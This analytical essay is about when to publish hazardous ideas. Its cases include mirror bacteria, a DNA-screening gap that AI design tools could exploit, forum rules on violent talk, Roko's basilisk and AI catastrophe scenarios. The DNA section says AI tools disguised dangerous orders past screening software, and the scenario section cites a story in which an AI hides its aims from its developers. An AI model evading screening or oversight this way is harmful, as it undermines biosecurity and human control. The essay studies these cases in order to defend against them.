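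Under Lewis's rule for forums, this was a striking idea to publicize as widely as possible, because it was obscure and potentially catastrophic. But Lewis would normally tell the few people who can reduce a risk, and here there was no such group, because nobody can patch a weakness in every living thing. The only reliable protection is for nobody to make the bacteria, which depends on every laboratory and funder that might otherwise support the work, including some that don't exist yet.

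The commentary *Biological risk from the mirror world* argues that the threat is avoidable "only if we have common knowledge of it". Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. A funder that turns down promising research will want to be confident that its rivals are doing the same, and a confidential letter can't assure it of that.

The value of reaching everyone can be large. Suppose that 40 laboratories will one day be able to make mirror bacteria. Each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so if nobody has warned it, and a 0.5 per cent chance if somebody has:

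| Who hears the warning (all figures invented) | Chance that at least one laboratory makes mirror bacteria |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 87% |
| 30 of the 40, in private | 48% |
| All 40, in public | 18% |

The ten laboratories that the private warning misses account for most of the remaining risk. With these figures, a public warning is the worse choice only if it has more than about a 37 per cent chance of leading somebody else to make the bacteria. The real threshold should be lower, because a person who made them after reading a warning might well intend harm, while a careless laboratory might at least contain them.

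The timing also made publication safer. Making mirror bacteria would take large investments and major technical advances, so a terrorist who read the article in 2024 could do nothing with it, and governments and funders had at least a decade to act. Defenders get no such head start when someone publishes a weakness that attackers can exploit today. But the article will still be available when the technology exists, so the warning will have been much less useful if no rules are in place by then.

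The authors doubted the danger at first. *Policy Forum* (2024), a summary of the article, says that they became deeply concerned and asked others to scrutinise their findings. They planned meetings for this purpose, including ones at universities in Manchester and Singapore. The concern of scientists who had been working towards the technology deserves some weight, since they had reason to hope it was safe.

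They recommend that nobody make mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that these would be safe, and they believe that this would have little effect on useful research. A chemist could agree with them fully about the danger and still object to how much research is restricted. Nobody can yet make a living mirror cell, so a ban on making one would stop no current work, but a ban on research that could lead to one might stop a good deal, depending on how many of the earlier steps it covers.

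A year after the warning, *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) discussed prevention in the Royal Society of Biology's magazine. There were still no mirror bacteria by late 2026, but this isn't evidence that the warning worked, because by its own estimate nobody could have made them so soon. Binding conditions on grants, or laws in the countries with the most capable laboratories, would be better evidence than meetings and articles, which show only that people heard the warning.

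### The gap in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI design tools could disguise a dangerous order. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested the idea on computers, and the software missed many of the disguised orders, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. They did not show that anything made from such an order would work, so it was unclear how much harm the flaw could allow.

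Horvitz and Wittmann took the problem to the heads of two large DNA suppliers, then brought in other specialists. One was Jacob Beal, whose company makes screening software. He asked, "Who can we safely tell?" The team decided that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be included. This is a sensible way to choose helpers but would be a bad way to decide what to publish, because someone able to repeat an experiment may never have thought of trying it.

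According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team worked discreetly for ten months and sent a fix to DNA companies around the world. Its paper came out in *Science* on 2 October 2025. Horvitz deliberately borrowed from the way software flaws are handled, but ten months is more than three times the 90 days that Project Zero gave vendors that year. Microsoft mentions no deadline or threat to publish.

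The companies apparently co-operated without being threatened. Unlike the software vendors in Schneier's history, a DNA supplier would find it hard to ignore a report that it might sell a weapon to a terrorist. James Diggans, of the supplier Twist Bioscience, said that the public wants to be able to trust such companies. He also chaired the industry's screening consortium, so the team could reach other suppliers through him. The repair was a software update, which costs far less than rebuilding anything. However, most of what outsiders know about this co-operation comes from participants, and the repair protects only the companies that install it.

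Attackers could then learn from the publication that a company with old software might have a gap. But other researchers gained a tested way to look for further gaps, and Horvitz expects there to be more.

### Tiered access

The team published its general finding but releases the hazardous details only to people who have passed a check, an arrangement called *tiered access*. A scientist who wants the data or code applies to IBBIS, a non-profit organisation for biological security, and gives a name, an employer and a purpose. A committee of experts then decides whether to grant access. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes several tiers of material, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.

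Letting laboratories apply for withheld data avoids one of the worst effects of secrecy. In the toxin case that Lewis and colleagues describe, other laboratories might then have found out sooner that existing treatments worked.

Under this arrangement, a capable scientist without a well-known employer may find it harder to get the committee's approval. Each approval also adds another person who could leak the material. If 50 people have it and each has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 22 per cent. The committee has to approve enough people for useful outside checking without approving so many that the material gradually becomes public.

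Two proposals from early 2026 would extend the idea well beyond a single paper. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), also in *Science*, proposes that governments and funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data that could make AI systems more dangerous. Nearly all other biological data would stay open, and governments would review the restrictions regularly. The other proposal, by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello for the security organisation NTI, would control access to the AI tools themselves, more strictly for riskier tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the two proposals and treats them as complementary.

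Both would be harder to carry out than Microsoft's arrangement. Horvitz's team created its hazardous data and could restrict access to it before anyone else had a copy. Much biological data is already public, and many of the design tools are open source, so people can keep using the copies they have. New restrictions would therefore work best on data not yet collected and tools not yet released, and would do little about the tools that worried Horvitz in 2023.

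### When the public needs to know

The three cases differ in whether anyone could repair the weakness, whether a private warning could reach the repairers, and whether the repairers needed a push:

| | Milk supply | Mirror bacteria | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could anyone repair the weakness? | Largely, over several years | No, but people can avoid creating the danger | Yes, with a software update, though new gaps are likely |
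| Could a private warning reach the repairers? | Yes, and one already had | No, there are too many and some are unknown | Yes, through a few companies and their consortium |
| Did action need public pressure? | Not for the early changes, perhaps for binding rules | It needed public knowledge, and laws may need pressure too | No |

Bakerlee and Alexanian argue that biological weaknesses call for more discretion because they are hard to patch. The mirror-bacteria warning is an exception because the danger did not exist yet and well-meaning scientists were the people most likely to create it. Secrecy would have kept the warning from the people who needed it. If terrorists could already exploit a weakness that was just as hard to patch, publishing it would help them, and defenders could do little about it.

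As far as anyone can tell, Jones's 2001 idea most resembled the milk attack. It concerned something that already existed and was run by identifiable organisations, which could probably have made it safer over several years. Wein's experience suggests that Jones should have gone to those organisations first, with a deadline for a reply. If none came, he could have told the public that a danger existed and what protection would cost, without revealing the method.

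Nobody is known to have carried out the attack that Wein and Liu described, but that doesn't show that publishing their paper was safe. Even if publication had created a 1 per cent chance of such an attack every year, the chance of none in the 21 years since would be 81 per cent. With enough lives at stake, publishing would then have been a terrible decision that happened to turn out well. The DNA paper has been public for only 14 months, which is even less of a test. The lack of an attack also doesn't show that the dairy industry's precautions worked, since there may have been nobody for them to stop.

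## The rules communities have adopted, and what they cost

Wein and Horvitz had months to decide what to publish, and experts to consult. Someone about to post to a mailing list usually decides in minutes, with only the list's rules and habits as a guide. Those rules vary a great deal, partly because they guard against different harms:

| Community | What the rule discourages or forbids | Who enforces it | What it is meant to prevent |
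|---|---|---|---|
| DIYbio, a list for amateur biologists | Nothing, but members argue back | Anyone who replies | Needless public alarm |
| Discussion groups on a biosecurity course | Brainstorming new biological harms | Facilitators and participants | Ideas reaching attackers |
| Extropians, as one member proposed in 2002 | Passing off personal opinions as the group's | Members themselves | Damage to the group's name |
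| LessWrong, 2012 | Advocating or asking about violence against identifiable people | Moderators | Violence and bad publicity |
| LessWrong, 2026 | Organising an attack | Moderators, who may call the police | Violence, and a false belief that members secretly favour it |
| Stop AI, a protest group | Speaking about violence | Moderators | Violence by people linked to the group |

### Arguing back on the DIYbio list

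At the end of the DIYbio list's first year, Daniel C. (2008), in *Scare Mongering?*, objected to a warning that children might misuse biology as they already misuse computers. He replied that most children who spread computer viruses use ready-made kits, while a child would have trouble setting up a home laboratory without his parents noticing.

Guido Núñez-Mujica was more worried that dwelling on far-fetched dangers would increase public resistance to the hobby and make unlikely events look certain. He pointed out that nobody calls the fire brigade and a team of doctors before cooking breakfast. Jeff Gritton answered that considering only the likely risks "seems like a template for a disaster story". Nadeem Mazen wanted amateurs to develop "a culture of fear and restraint" while their projects were still simple.

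Tversky and Koehler's work on unpacking partly supports Núñez-Mujica, since people usually judge a danger more probable when somebody describes it in detail. But his objection was about the hobby's image, and a group that avoids talking about danger to protect its image may also fail to prepare for it.

Terry Parks, who had designed microprocessors for 25 years, wrote that no chip had ever worked correctly the first time, and he expected no better from engineered life. He proposed a formula for judging a project:

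goodness = (chance of success × benefit) ÷ (chance of catastrophe × cost)

He treated the loss of all life as infinitely bad, so he would accept only a zero chance of it. Kay Aull replied that the chance is not zero without the technology either. Aull preferred to multiply the *change* in each outcome's probability by that outcome's consequences and add up the results.

Aull's method is better, because Parks's formula gives a score of zero to every choice that carries any chance of catastrophe, so it cannot rank them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophic epidemic this century is 2 per cent without amateur biology. If amateurs' accidents add 0.1 percentage points and the cheap tests they invent remove 0.3, the hobby lowers the risk to 1.8 per cent, yet Parks would have to reject it. A rule that a post must have no chance of helping an attacker has the same problem,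 because it would forbid every warning. But Aull's method needs figures that nobody on the list had, and Aull admitted to relying on instinct.

In the same thread, Bryan Bishop pasted a long passage by the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with existential risk. The foundation doubted that codes of conduct could do much against deliberate misuse. It argued that a code can remind biologists to work safely every day, but that to recognise an experiment that would make weapons easier to build, a biologist must know the history of weapons programmes, which few biologists study. The foundation advised anyone who suspected they had such an experiment to ask a qualified outsider first. It also wanted scientists to keep track of one another, because American intelligence had looked for a Nazi bomb project by asking which physicists had suddenly stopped teaching. The passage also named several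 kinds of attack, and the next few replies were about other things.

Nearly five years later, Aronesty (2013, *Bioweapon Existential Risks*) sent the list a scenario for a biological attack, which he had also sent to a list about existential risk. He thought one knowledgeable person could carry it out, and proposed central screening of DNA orders. Andreas Sturm replied that it would take far more people and testing. Avery Louie said that companies already screened orders, and asked why nobody was using the same tools to cure cancer if they worked so well. Cathal Garvey, who had studied gene therapy for three and a half years, was the bluntest, arguing that biological weapons make poor weapons and bring international outrage on whoever uses them. None of them said Aronesty should have kept the idea to himself.

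The argument probably left readers thinking that the attack was harder than Aronesty had claimed. That is useful, because a claim of simplicity had caught al-Zawahiri's attention. But the argument also drew out more detail than the original post contained. When Louie asked which papers discussed such scenarios, Aronesty listed five. Another member pointed out a gap in the screening. Explaining exactly why an attack would fail also tells an attacker which problems to solve, so a general rebuttal, such as a reminder of how Aum Shinrikyo failed, is safer than a technical one.

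Groups of amateur biologists from Europe and North America each drafted a code of ethics at separate congresses in 2011. Both codes commit amateurs to safety and peaceful purposes, but neither sets a penalty. Both also encourage people to share ideas, knowledge and data, and make no exception for dangerous ideas.

The FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction began contacting amateur biologists at around the same time. Its agents went to their events, asked them to report anything suspicious, and in 2012 held a meeting for them in California. A hobbyist with a worrying idea could therefore take it to an official who expected to hear from people like him, which Jones could not do in 2001. But amateurs also had reason to be wary of the FBI, which in 2004 had investigated the artist Steve Kurtz for bioterrorism over harmless bacteria he used in his art. Prosecutors charged him with fraud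 instead, and a judge did not dismiss the case until 2008.

### Written guidance for beginners

Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote their guidance for small discussion groups and call it a work in progress, not an official policy. The version of May 2024 makes six recommendations:

1. Avoid brainstorming new ways to cause harm with biology.
2. Where possible, discuss threats through well-known historical examples.
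3. Concentrate on defences that work against many threats and have few drawbacks.
4. Consult others before acting, for example before publishing a blog post or organising a hackathon.
5. Step in kindly if a discussion drifts towards hazardous information.
6. Use the available resources, and ask for help.

Only the first tells people not to discuss something. Bakerlee and Alexanian support it because they fear that well-meaning discussion groups could end up producing the great majority of new ideas for causing the most extreme catastrophes, which many people who work on biosecurity do not focus on.

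They also give beginners a list of subjects that seem safe, which they checked with experienced colleagues. Some of the entries show where they draw the line:

| Generally safe to discuss | Hazardous |
|---|---|
| An imaginary virus, described only by how deadly and contagious it is | The biology that would make it so |
| The fact that some DNA suppliers do not screen orders properly | Which suppliers they are |
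| How much AI models can tell people about well-known weapons | How well AI models can think up new ones |

The first two rows resemble Turchin's division between strategy and technical detail. The third row differs because it includes even a general finding about AI as a possible hazard.

Bakerlee and Alexanian suggest four ways to respond when a conversation goes wrong. Anyone can *interrupt* and say that the discussion makes them uncomfortable. They can *reframe* it by substituting a historical case or the imaginary virus. They can *redirect* it to another subject without giving a reason, in case an open objection draws attention to the idea. Or they can *act later*, perhaps by talking to the speaker in private, or do nothing.

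Redirecting the conversation draws the least attention to a hazard, but it is also the least effective way to teach the rule, because a beginner who doesn't notice the change of subject may raise the same idea somewhere else. Bakerlee and Alexanian admit they have no great general advice for people who have thought about the matter and still disagree about how dangerous something is. All of these methods suit a conversation better than a mailing list, where every subscriber receives the whole idea before anyone can interrupt.

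The guidance is less strict about work that somebody can act on. It endorses most published tests of whether AI models help people misuse biology, because the results can lead developers and governments to improve security, and because the tests have concentrated on known dangers. It also advises laboratory scientists not to panic about a project no easier to misuse than a typical academic thesis.

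### What secrecy costs newcomers

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that such caution distorts the field's priorities and makes newcomers depend on authority. Senior people disagree about what counts as hazardous, so beginners cannot learn the rule by watching them. Explaining a beginner's mistake may also require repeating the hazardous information. The critic says beginners therefore defer to a few experienced people, above all the staff of the field's main funder, Open Philanthropy, who are unusually cautious and have little time to explain their reasoning. A researcher told the critic that some newcomers treat a short list of approved defences as "gospel" and rarely look beyond it.

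The critic's best example is a stockpile of high-quality respirators. At $500 each, enough for 1 per cent of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion. Because respirators last about five years, maintaining the stockpile would cost $8 billion a year, excluding storage. A government will want to know what danger could justify that, and advocates who cannot say may look as if they have something to hide. The critic also quoted someone who recalled that a professor broadly sympathetic to the cause could not understand how people expected to solve a problem without discussing its nature.

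Advocates can partly answer this objection with Bakerlee and Alexanian's imaginary virus. They can describe what such a virus would do to a country without respirators and how much damage a stockpile would prevent. If the stockpile would prevent $4 trillion of damage, it would pay for itself as long as the chance of such an outbreak was above 0.2 per cent a year ($8 billion ÷ $4 trillion). But an imaginary virus can't show whether the chance is that high, so people outside the trusted circle have to guess or take somebody's word for it.

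The critic suggested a written manual, a hotline for newcomers unsure whether something is hazardous, and a closed, carefully moderated forum. A grant-maker who replied thought that much of the field's secrecy came from the time it takes to write up decisions and from funders' worries about their public image and relations with donors, rather than from concern about hazards. These problems seemed easier to fix than the disagreement over hazards.

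The experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours, all at least mid-career, do disagree as much as the critic said. Of the 11 whose answers it published, roughly four wanted more openness, one wanted to inform the public only when absolutely necessary, and the other six fell in between. 80,000 Hours chose the experts itself, so their answers may not represent the whole field, but a newcomer could still get opposite advice from two respected people.

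The most cautious expert pointed out that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets. This expert wanted the field to recruit specialists but never to become a mass movement. An expert on the other side thought that other people's secrecy caused bigger problems than the difficulty of handling sensitive information, and that a few people had used concern about hazards to gain a great deal of power. This expert had checked those people's reasoning on other subjects where possible, and thought they made too many mistakes to deserve so much trust. The accusation is serious but hard to assess, because neither the accuser nor the accused are named.

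One expert thought that exciting stories about garage-built weapons inspire attackers, while an honest account of the expense, the delays and the likelihood of getting caught would put them off. This defense of openness fits what Garvey did on the DIYbio list. The expert also complained that governments keep some of the sequences they consider dangerous secret from the companies that check DNA orders, even though those companies are supposed to use that information.

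Another expert gave 80,000 Hours three questions to ask before sharing something: whether sharing it is necessary to prompt action, whether the listener has the power to act, and whether the listener can be discreet. If any answer is no, this expert thinks hard about whether to share and often consults colleagues. Posting Jones's idea to the Extropians would have failed the third question, and probably the second. Telling one well-placed person, as Yudkowsky advised, could have passed all three. Academics have a harder time finding such a person than people who work with a government do. An expert in the government sector explained that contractors have a procedure for classifying a new weakness, and wanted something similar for researchers outside government.

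### Protecting the group's name

In May 2002 the Extropians argued about whether members had a duty to protect the group's reputation. One member said they did, and warned that opponents might join the list to monitor it. Lee Corbin was disappointed. He remembered members posting "in a completely open and fearless search for the truth", and thought the warning might mark a turning point. Newstrom answered that opponents did not need to join, because anyone could use Google to find a racist or violent post in the public archive, and might take it for the official view of the Extropians.

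Newstrom asked members to present radical proposals as their own instead of implying that the group, or Extropian principles, supported them. He did not want to forbid any subject, and his rule has almost no downside because people can still say what they like. It also puts the attribution in the post itself, where a stranger who arrives from a search engine has some chance of seeing it.

But his own evidence suggests the rule would have achieved little. When another member asked for examples of outsiders who thought the Extropians were racists, Newstrom said the worst case was a group of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who called themselves Extropians. They had used a stolen address list to send offensive material to new students, and the campus press attacked "Extropians" for it. These students had their own mailing lists and newsletter, so a rule on the main list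 would not have restrained them. A label also does not protect the person who writes the post. In 2001 Bradbury had put his own name to his argument about genocide, and Sandberg still expected somebody to use it against the whole group.

Yudkowsky went further in 2012, proposing to let LessWrong moderators delete any post or comment that advocated or "asked about" violence against sufficiently identifiable real people or groups, along with replies that would let a reader picture it. The proposal also covered talk of breaking laws that the authorities actually enforce against middle-class people, such as kidnapping laws.

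Yudkowsky argued that such talk makes violence more likely and makes the site look bad, and that many other forums delete it without any ill effect. He also thought it useless, because discussing a crime promotes it if it is a bad idea, and announcing it on the internet would be a mistake even if it were somehow a good one. One member objected that people discuss a plan to find out whether it is good, so Yudkowsky could not assume that the discussion was worthless. The objection has some force for moral questions, but very little for a plan against a named person, who has good reason to feel threatened while others debate it.

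Yudkowsky was also worried about critics who said that his institute's warnings about AI implied violence against AI researchers. He wanted to be able to answer that LessWrong deleted such talk. Several members thought deleting it would backfire, as a deletion on the site in 2010 already had. One compared LessWrong to a blogger suspected of antisemitism, who would clear himself more convincingly by refuting a comment that called for murder than by deleting it. Others thought that forbidden arguments would seem stronger than they were, or that outsiders would wonder why LessWrong needed the rule.

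Members also had trouble telling what the rule covered. They asked about wars, revolutions and self-defence, and one asked what such a rule would have forbidden 250, 100 or 50 years earlier, when a call to free slaves or break an unjust law could have fallen under it. The words "asked about" made the scope even less clear, because they plainly covered Bradbury's question about whether genocide was justified but might also have covered someone like Jones, who wanted to stop an attack. A narrower rule against *proposing* violence would have applied to Bradbury but not to Jones.

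Members gave little evidence about whether LessWrong needed a rule. Criticism had led the author to withdraw the post that prompted the rule, so ordinary argument had been enough that time. But one commenter reported that someone had considered suicide "somewhat seriously" after reading an earlier hypothetical discussion on the site. Friends talked that person out of it, at least for a while. This is only one report, but it shows that some readers may take a discussion seriously even when it is called hypothetical.

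### Violent talk in AI-protest groups

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt, according to *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested* (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, 2026). The 20-year-old suspect had joined the public forums of PauseAI and Stop AI, which both campaign against the development of advanced AI. PauseAI uses only lawful methods, while Stop AI also uses civil disobedience. Stop AI's founders had previously belonged to PauseAI, but Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American counterpart, said in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) that she had "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law.

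According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the suspect had posted 34 messages on its Discord forum in about two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. They banned him after the attack. Discord also banned him, for what it called "off-platform behavior", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

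Stop AI had been stricter. It said the suspect introduced himself on its forum several months before the attack and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm "yes", and he stopped posting there. Both groups gave these accounts of their own conduct while reporters were asking whether they shared the blame, though the police can check much of what they said.

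Stop AI's rule worked as intended, since he did not discuss violence on its forum, but it also meant nobody there could argue with him or learn what he was thinking. One case cannot show whether a longer conversation would have changed his mind or introduced him to people who agreed with him.

PauseAI's warning could not have been strong evidence of danger either. Suppose one of a forum's 10,000 members will commit an attack. Moderators find something ambiguous in the posts of 1 per cent of the harmless members and have a 50 per cent chance of noticing the attacker. They will warn roughly 100 harmless people, and each person warned will have only about a 1 in 200 chance of being the attacker. Moderators can reasonably warn people on such weak evidence, but reporting everyone they warned would waste police time.

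Rules for a public forum also do not control what a group's leaders say to each other. In November 2025 one of Stop AI's co-founders allegedly assaulted another leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Goldman reports that callers then told police he was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Stop AI says it removed him from the group in 2025. He was still missing in April 2026.

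Other organisations quickly condemned the attack on Altman's home. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, and its president called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), published the same day. Condemning an attack afterwards requires no sacrifice from a group, so it is weaker evidence of the group's attitude than a rule the group was already enforcing.

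Enforcing a rule can leave bystanders unsure what happened when they can't see everything the moderators saw. In an undated notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, brook announced a one-month ban for "promoting violence". A user who had read the banned person's public comments thought this description was inaccurate, or at least misleading, but acknowledged that the moderators might have acted on a deleted comment or a private message.

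### LessWrong changes its mind

By 2026 LessWrong was allowing people to advocate violence in general terms. Oliver Habryka, who heads its moderation, said he would probably take down and report to the police a post that invited others to join an attack. He had also stopped one user from sending private messages. But he wanted people to make general arguments for violence in the open, where other members could oppose them. He intended to decide cases as they arose.

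jimrandomh, a LessWrong developer, was not worried that such arguments would persuade many members. He was worried that readers would wrongly conclude that others were secretly more sympathetic to violence than they appeared, and thought that visible censorship would encourage this mistake.

Samin (2026), in *There should be a discussion about LW's policy*, thought that open discussion would reassure people less than its defenders hoped. Anyone who supported violence would have legal and personal reasons to hide it, so readers would expect senior members to oppose it in public whatever they believed. For example, suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that 1 per cent or 20 per cent of members privately favour violence. If moderators delete all discussion, he learns nothing about which figure is right. If 30 members picked at random reply honestly to a post advocating violence, and all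 oppose it, the chance that the true figure is 20 per cent falls from one half to about 1 in 600. But if nine in ten supporters would pretend to be opponents, the same 30 replies lower it only to 36 per cent.

Samin's main fear was that violent people would use LessWrong to find each other. He also pointed out that the site automatically limits how often unpopular members can post. Someone who argues for violence may make his case once and then be unable to answer the replies, which is unlikely to change his mind. If LessWrong says it reports violent posts to the police, the people it most wants to dissuade may not post at all.

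Samin at first thought LessWrong allowed even specific calls for violence, and he apologised when Habryka explained the policy. They still disagreed about posts that call for violence against particular people without organising anything. Samin wanted to forbid a post if a sympathetic reader could use it as a starting point for action. This test is clearer than one based on "asking about" violence, and it would still allow most philosophical and historical discussion.

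They also disagreed about what to do with a bad post. jimrandomh compared demands for its deletion to demands that the police destroy their body camera footage. Another member replied that removing something from public view does not destroy it. PauseAI had just faced the same problem when one of its moderators started deleting the suspect's messages, as PauseAI normally does when it bans someone. Colleagues stepped in once they realised that investigators might need the messages. Samin suggested hiding such posts while keeping copies for the police, which would address most of the concern about evidence.

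Yudkowsky also changed his approach. In 2012 he wrote that no good could come of discussing whether his views implied violence. Three days after the attack on Altman's home, he explained at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) why unlawful violence would not prevent a disaster from AI. He argued that stopping one company or researcher would achieve nothing because others would carry on, so only a law that applied everywhere could work. He added that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones.

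A public refutation of this kind can persuade people whom a deletion would only silence. It has the same weakness as the replies that disputed only Bradbury's premises, since a reader who thinks he has found an exception may feel free to act on it. But someone who already believes that the end justifies the means is unlikely to listen to any other kind of argument.

### What the law forbids

American law depends heavily on intent. Section 842(p) of title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime to teach or distribute information on how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, intending that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give a particular person such information knowing that this person plans such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Jones would not have broken this law by posting his idea as a warning, even if an attacker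 had read it.

The First Amendment also protects most general advocacy of violence. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may punish such advocacy only if the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Habryka said he would apply roughly this standard on LessWrong, though he summarized it as requiring that the advocacy succeed, while the Court requires only that success be likely.

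British law requires less proof of intent. Under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, a person can commit an offence by recording or possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or by viewing it online. Prosecutors do not have to prove a terrorist purpose. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and since 2019 this has expressly included journalism and academic research. The courts have also limited the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation. Distributing terrorist publications is a separate offence under section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006, and recklessness can be enough to commit it.

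These laws partly answer Sandberg's 2001 question about who counts as a terrorist when a public fact leads to an attack. Under the American statute, a person who mentions the fact, or who points out that an attacker could use it, commits a crime only if he means to help an attacker or knowingly helps one. In Britain, the person who mentions the fact would almost certainly be safe too, but the person who points out its use might need a reasonable excuse if he had written down enough detail to be of practical use.

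## Does describing AI catastrophes do harm of its own?

Most rules about attack scenarios assume the danger is that a human reader might use the idea. When the imagined attacker is an AI system, some people also worry that the description might torment a human reader or teach a machine that AI systems turn on people. Yudkowsky's worry about human readers led to LessWrong's best-known deletion, which members still brought up two years later when arguing over his proposed rule on violence.

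### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI might blackmail living people. Yudkowsky had proposed that an ideal AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought for longer. Roko argued that such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible, so it might punish anyone who had known about existential risk but had not given all their spare income to reducing it. The threat could influence only people who had thought of it, so reading the post would supposedly put someone at risk. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko meant it as a reason not to build that kind of AI.

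Other users mostly rejected the argument, according to *Roko's basilisk*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum. They objected that once the AI existed, it would gain nothing by spending resources to punish people for past decisions. Yudkowsky also thought Roko was wrong and called him an idiot, but he still deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject. He wrote that he wanted to spare readers "horrible nightmares". Roko had mentioned that someone at Yudkowsky's institute was already having them. Yudkowsky also feared that thinking about such threats in enough detail could give a future AI a reason to carry them out.

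Moderators also removed some later comments about the affair without telling the commenters. In *Best career models for doing research?*, a thread from December 2010, one member described noticing that nobody was answering a comment, then finding that it was gone.

A user called waitingforgodel also protested that same month, in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*. Seven weeks earlier, waitingforgodel had vowed to raise existential risk by 0.0001 per cent whenever Yudkowsky censored something. The user now claimed to have done so by sending e-mails promoting a law that waitingforgodel expected to make a safe AI less likely. One reader calculated that, with about 6.79 billion people alive, this meant 6,790 expected deaths for one deleted post. Nobody could check whether the e-mails had any such effect. According to waitingforgodel, Yudkowsky thought the only correct response was to ignore the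 threat. He gave the same advice about blackmail by a future AI.

Readers disagreed about whether the original idea had hurt anyone. Some thought it silly, while several wished they had never read it. One reader took the post seriously only after learning that others thought it worth censoring, and then suffered "severe mental trauma". This reader attributed much of the distress to existing anxiety, depression and isolation. This is only one account, but it suggests that deleting the post caused some of the harm it was supposed to prevent.

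The ban also made the idea famous. LessWrong users could not discuss it on their own site, so for several years most people learned about it from RationalWiki, an outside website whose editors wrongly thought that LessWrong users believed the argument. In 2014 Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he had never thought Roko's version might be right, but had feared some variant could be. He thought the probability of harm was irrelevant because he saw no possible benefit in reading about any version.

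Even a tiny chance of harm is a reason not to publish a post that has no benefit. But Roko was criticising a plan for AI, and a sound criticism would have been useful to the people making it. Yudkowsky also left out the harm that a conspicuous deletion could do. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, called the response "a bad strategy" whether or not the idea was dangerous. Scolding Roko in public drew attention to the argument, which was a mistake if someone might have repaired it. If nobody could, a long ban was a poor way to teach people to handle real hazards carefully.

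However, the affair is only weak evidence that censorship usually fails. A commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that people hear only about the attempts that fail, and said that a Reddit forum had automatically removed every post about one company for more than a year before anyone noticed. Silent removal may hide an idea better, but the LessWrong members who discovered it became suspicious of the moderators.

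### Why people publish AI scenarios

People who warn about AI have a practical reason to describe catastrophes in detail. Sceptics ask how a computer program could kill everyone. The general answer is that something much cleverer than people would find a way, just as a chess champion will beat a beginner who cannot predict the moves. But this gives a sceptic nothing to examine, and it can sound like an excuse for not having an answer.

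In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project describes in general terms what it expects: within 2 to 10 years AI will begin improving itself, until it is so capable that present arguments about what it "can't possibly do" no longer matter. The organisation's earlier *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is far more specific. It tells a detailed story about how AI companies might lose control of their systems, with one ending in which humanity dies and another in which people slow down and keep control. Much of the story concerns how the danger arises. For example, an AI called Agent-4 learns to value success at its tasks because its training rewards success, and comes to treat its developers' rules as an annoying constraint.

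*Hundred ways a superintelligence could kill you (non-serious exercise)*, posted on LessWrong in March 2026, has a very different purpose. The author wrote it "just for fun", in one sitting and without research, and stopped out of boredom after 56 entries. The entries, mostly a sentence or two long, describe how people could die but not why an AI would want to kill them. Many are variations on one another or depend on technology that doesn't exist. The list supports Schneier's view that ideas for catastrophes are easy to produce. It could show a sceptic that there are many conceivable routes to catastrophe, but not whether any of them is likely.

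*AI 2027* is more useful to defenders because it describes intermediate steps. The 9/11 Commission wanted analysts to identify the signs that would precede an attack, and an AI story with a timeline can suggest some, such as a system that hides its aims from its developers. But a story about an AI attacker can also help a human attacker if it explains a step that a person could carry out, so Turchin's advice to leave out technical details still applies.

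### What a story can and cannot show

A specific story invites a rebuttal of that story alone. Suppose an AI could cause a catastrophe in 20 independent ways, each with a 1 per cent chance, so that the chance of at least one is about 18 per cent. A sceptic who refutes one of them lowers the total only to about 17 per cent, but may believe he has shown there is no danger. A better sceptic would look for an assumption that all 20 share, such as that the AI wants to harm people or that nobody would notice its preparations.

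Stories also mislead people in the other direction. If a story needs ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole story has only about an 11 per cent chance of coming true. Yet each added detail may make it more convincing, and support theory predicts that a long list of dangers will make the total risk seem larger. The list of a hundred ways warned readers that the methods were not equally likely, but did not say which were more likely. In the LessWrong argument of 2010, one member treated any attempt to direct attention to a single unlikely disaster as a reason to discount that disaster. That is a sensible defence against manipulation but a bad way to treat a scenario that comes with evidence.

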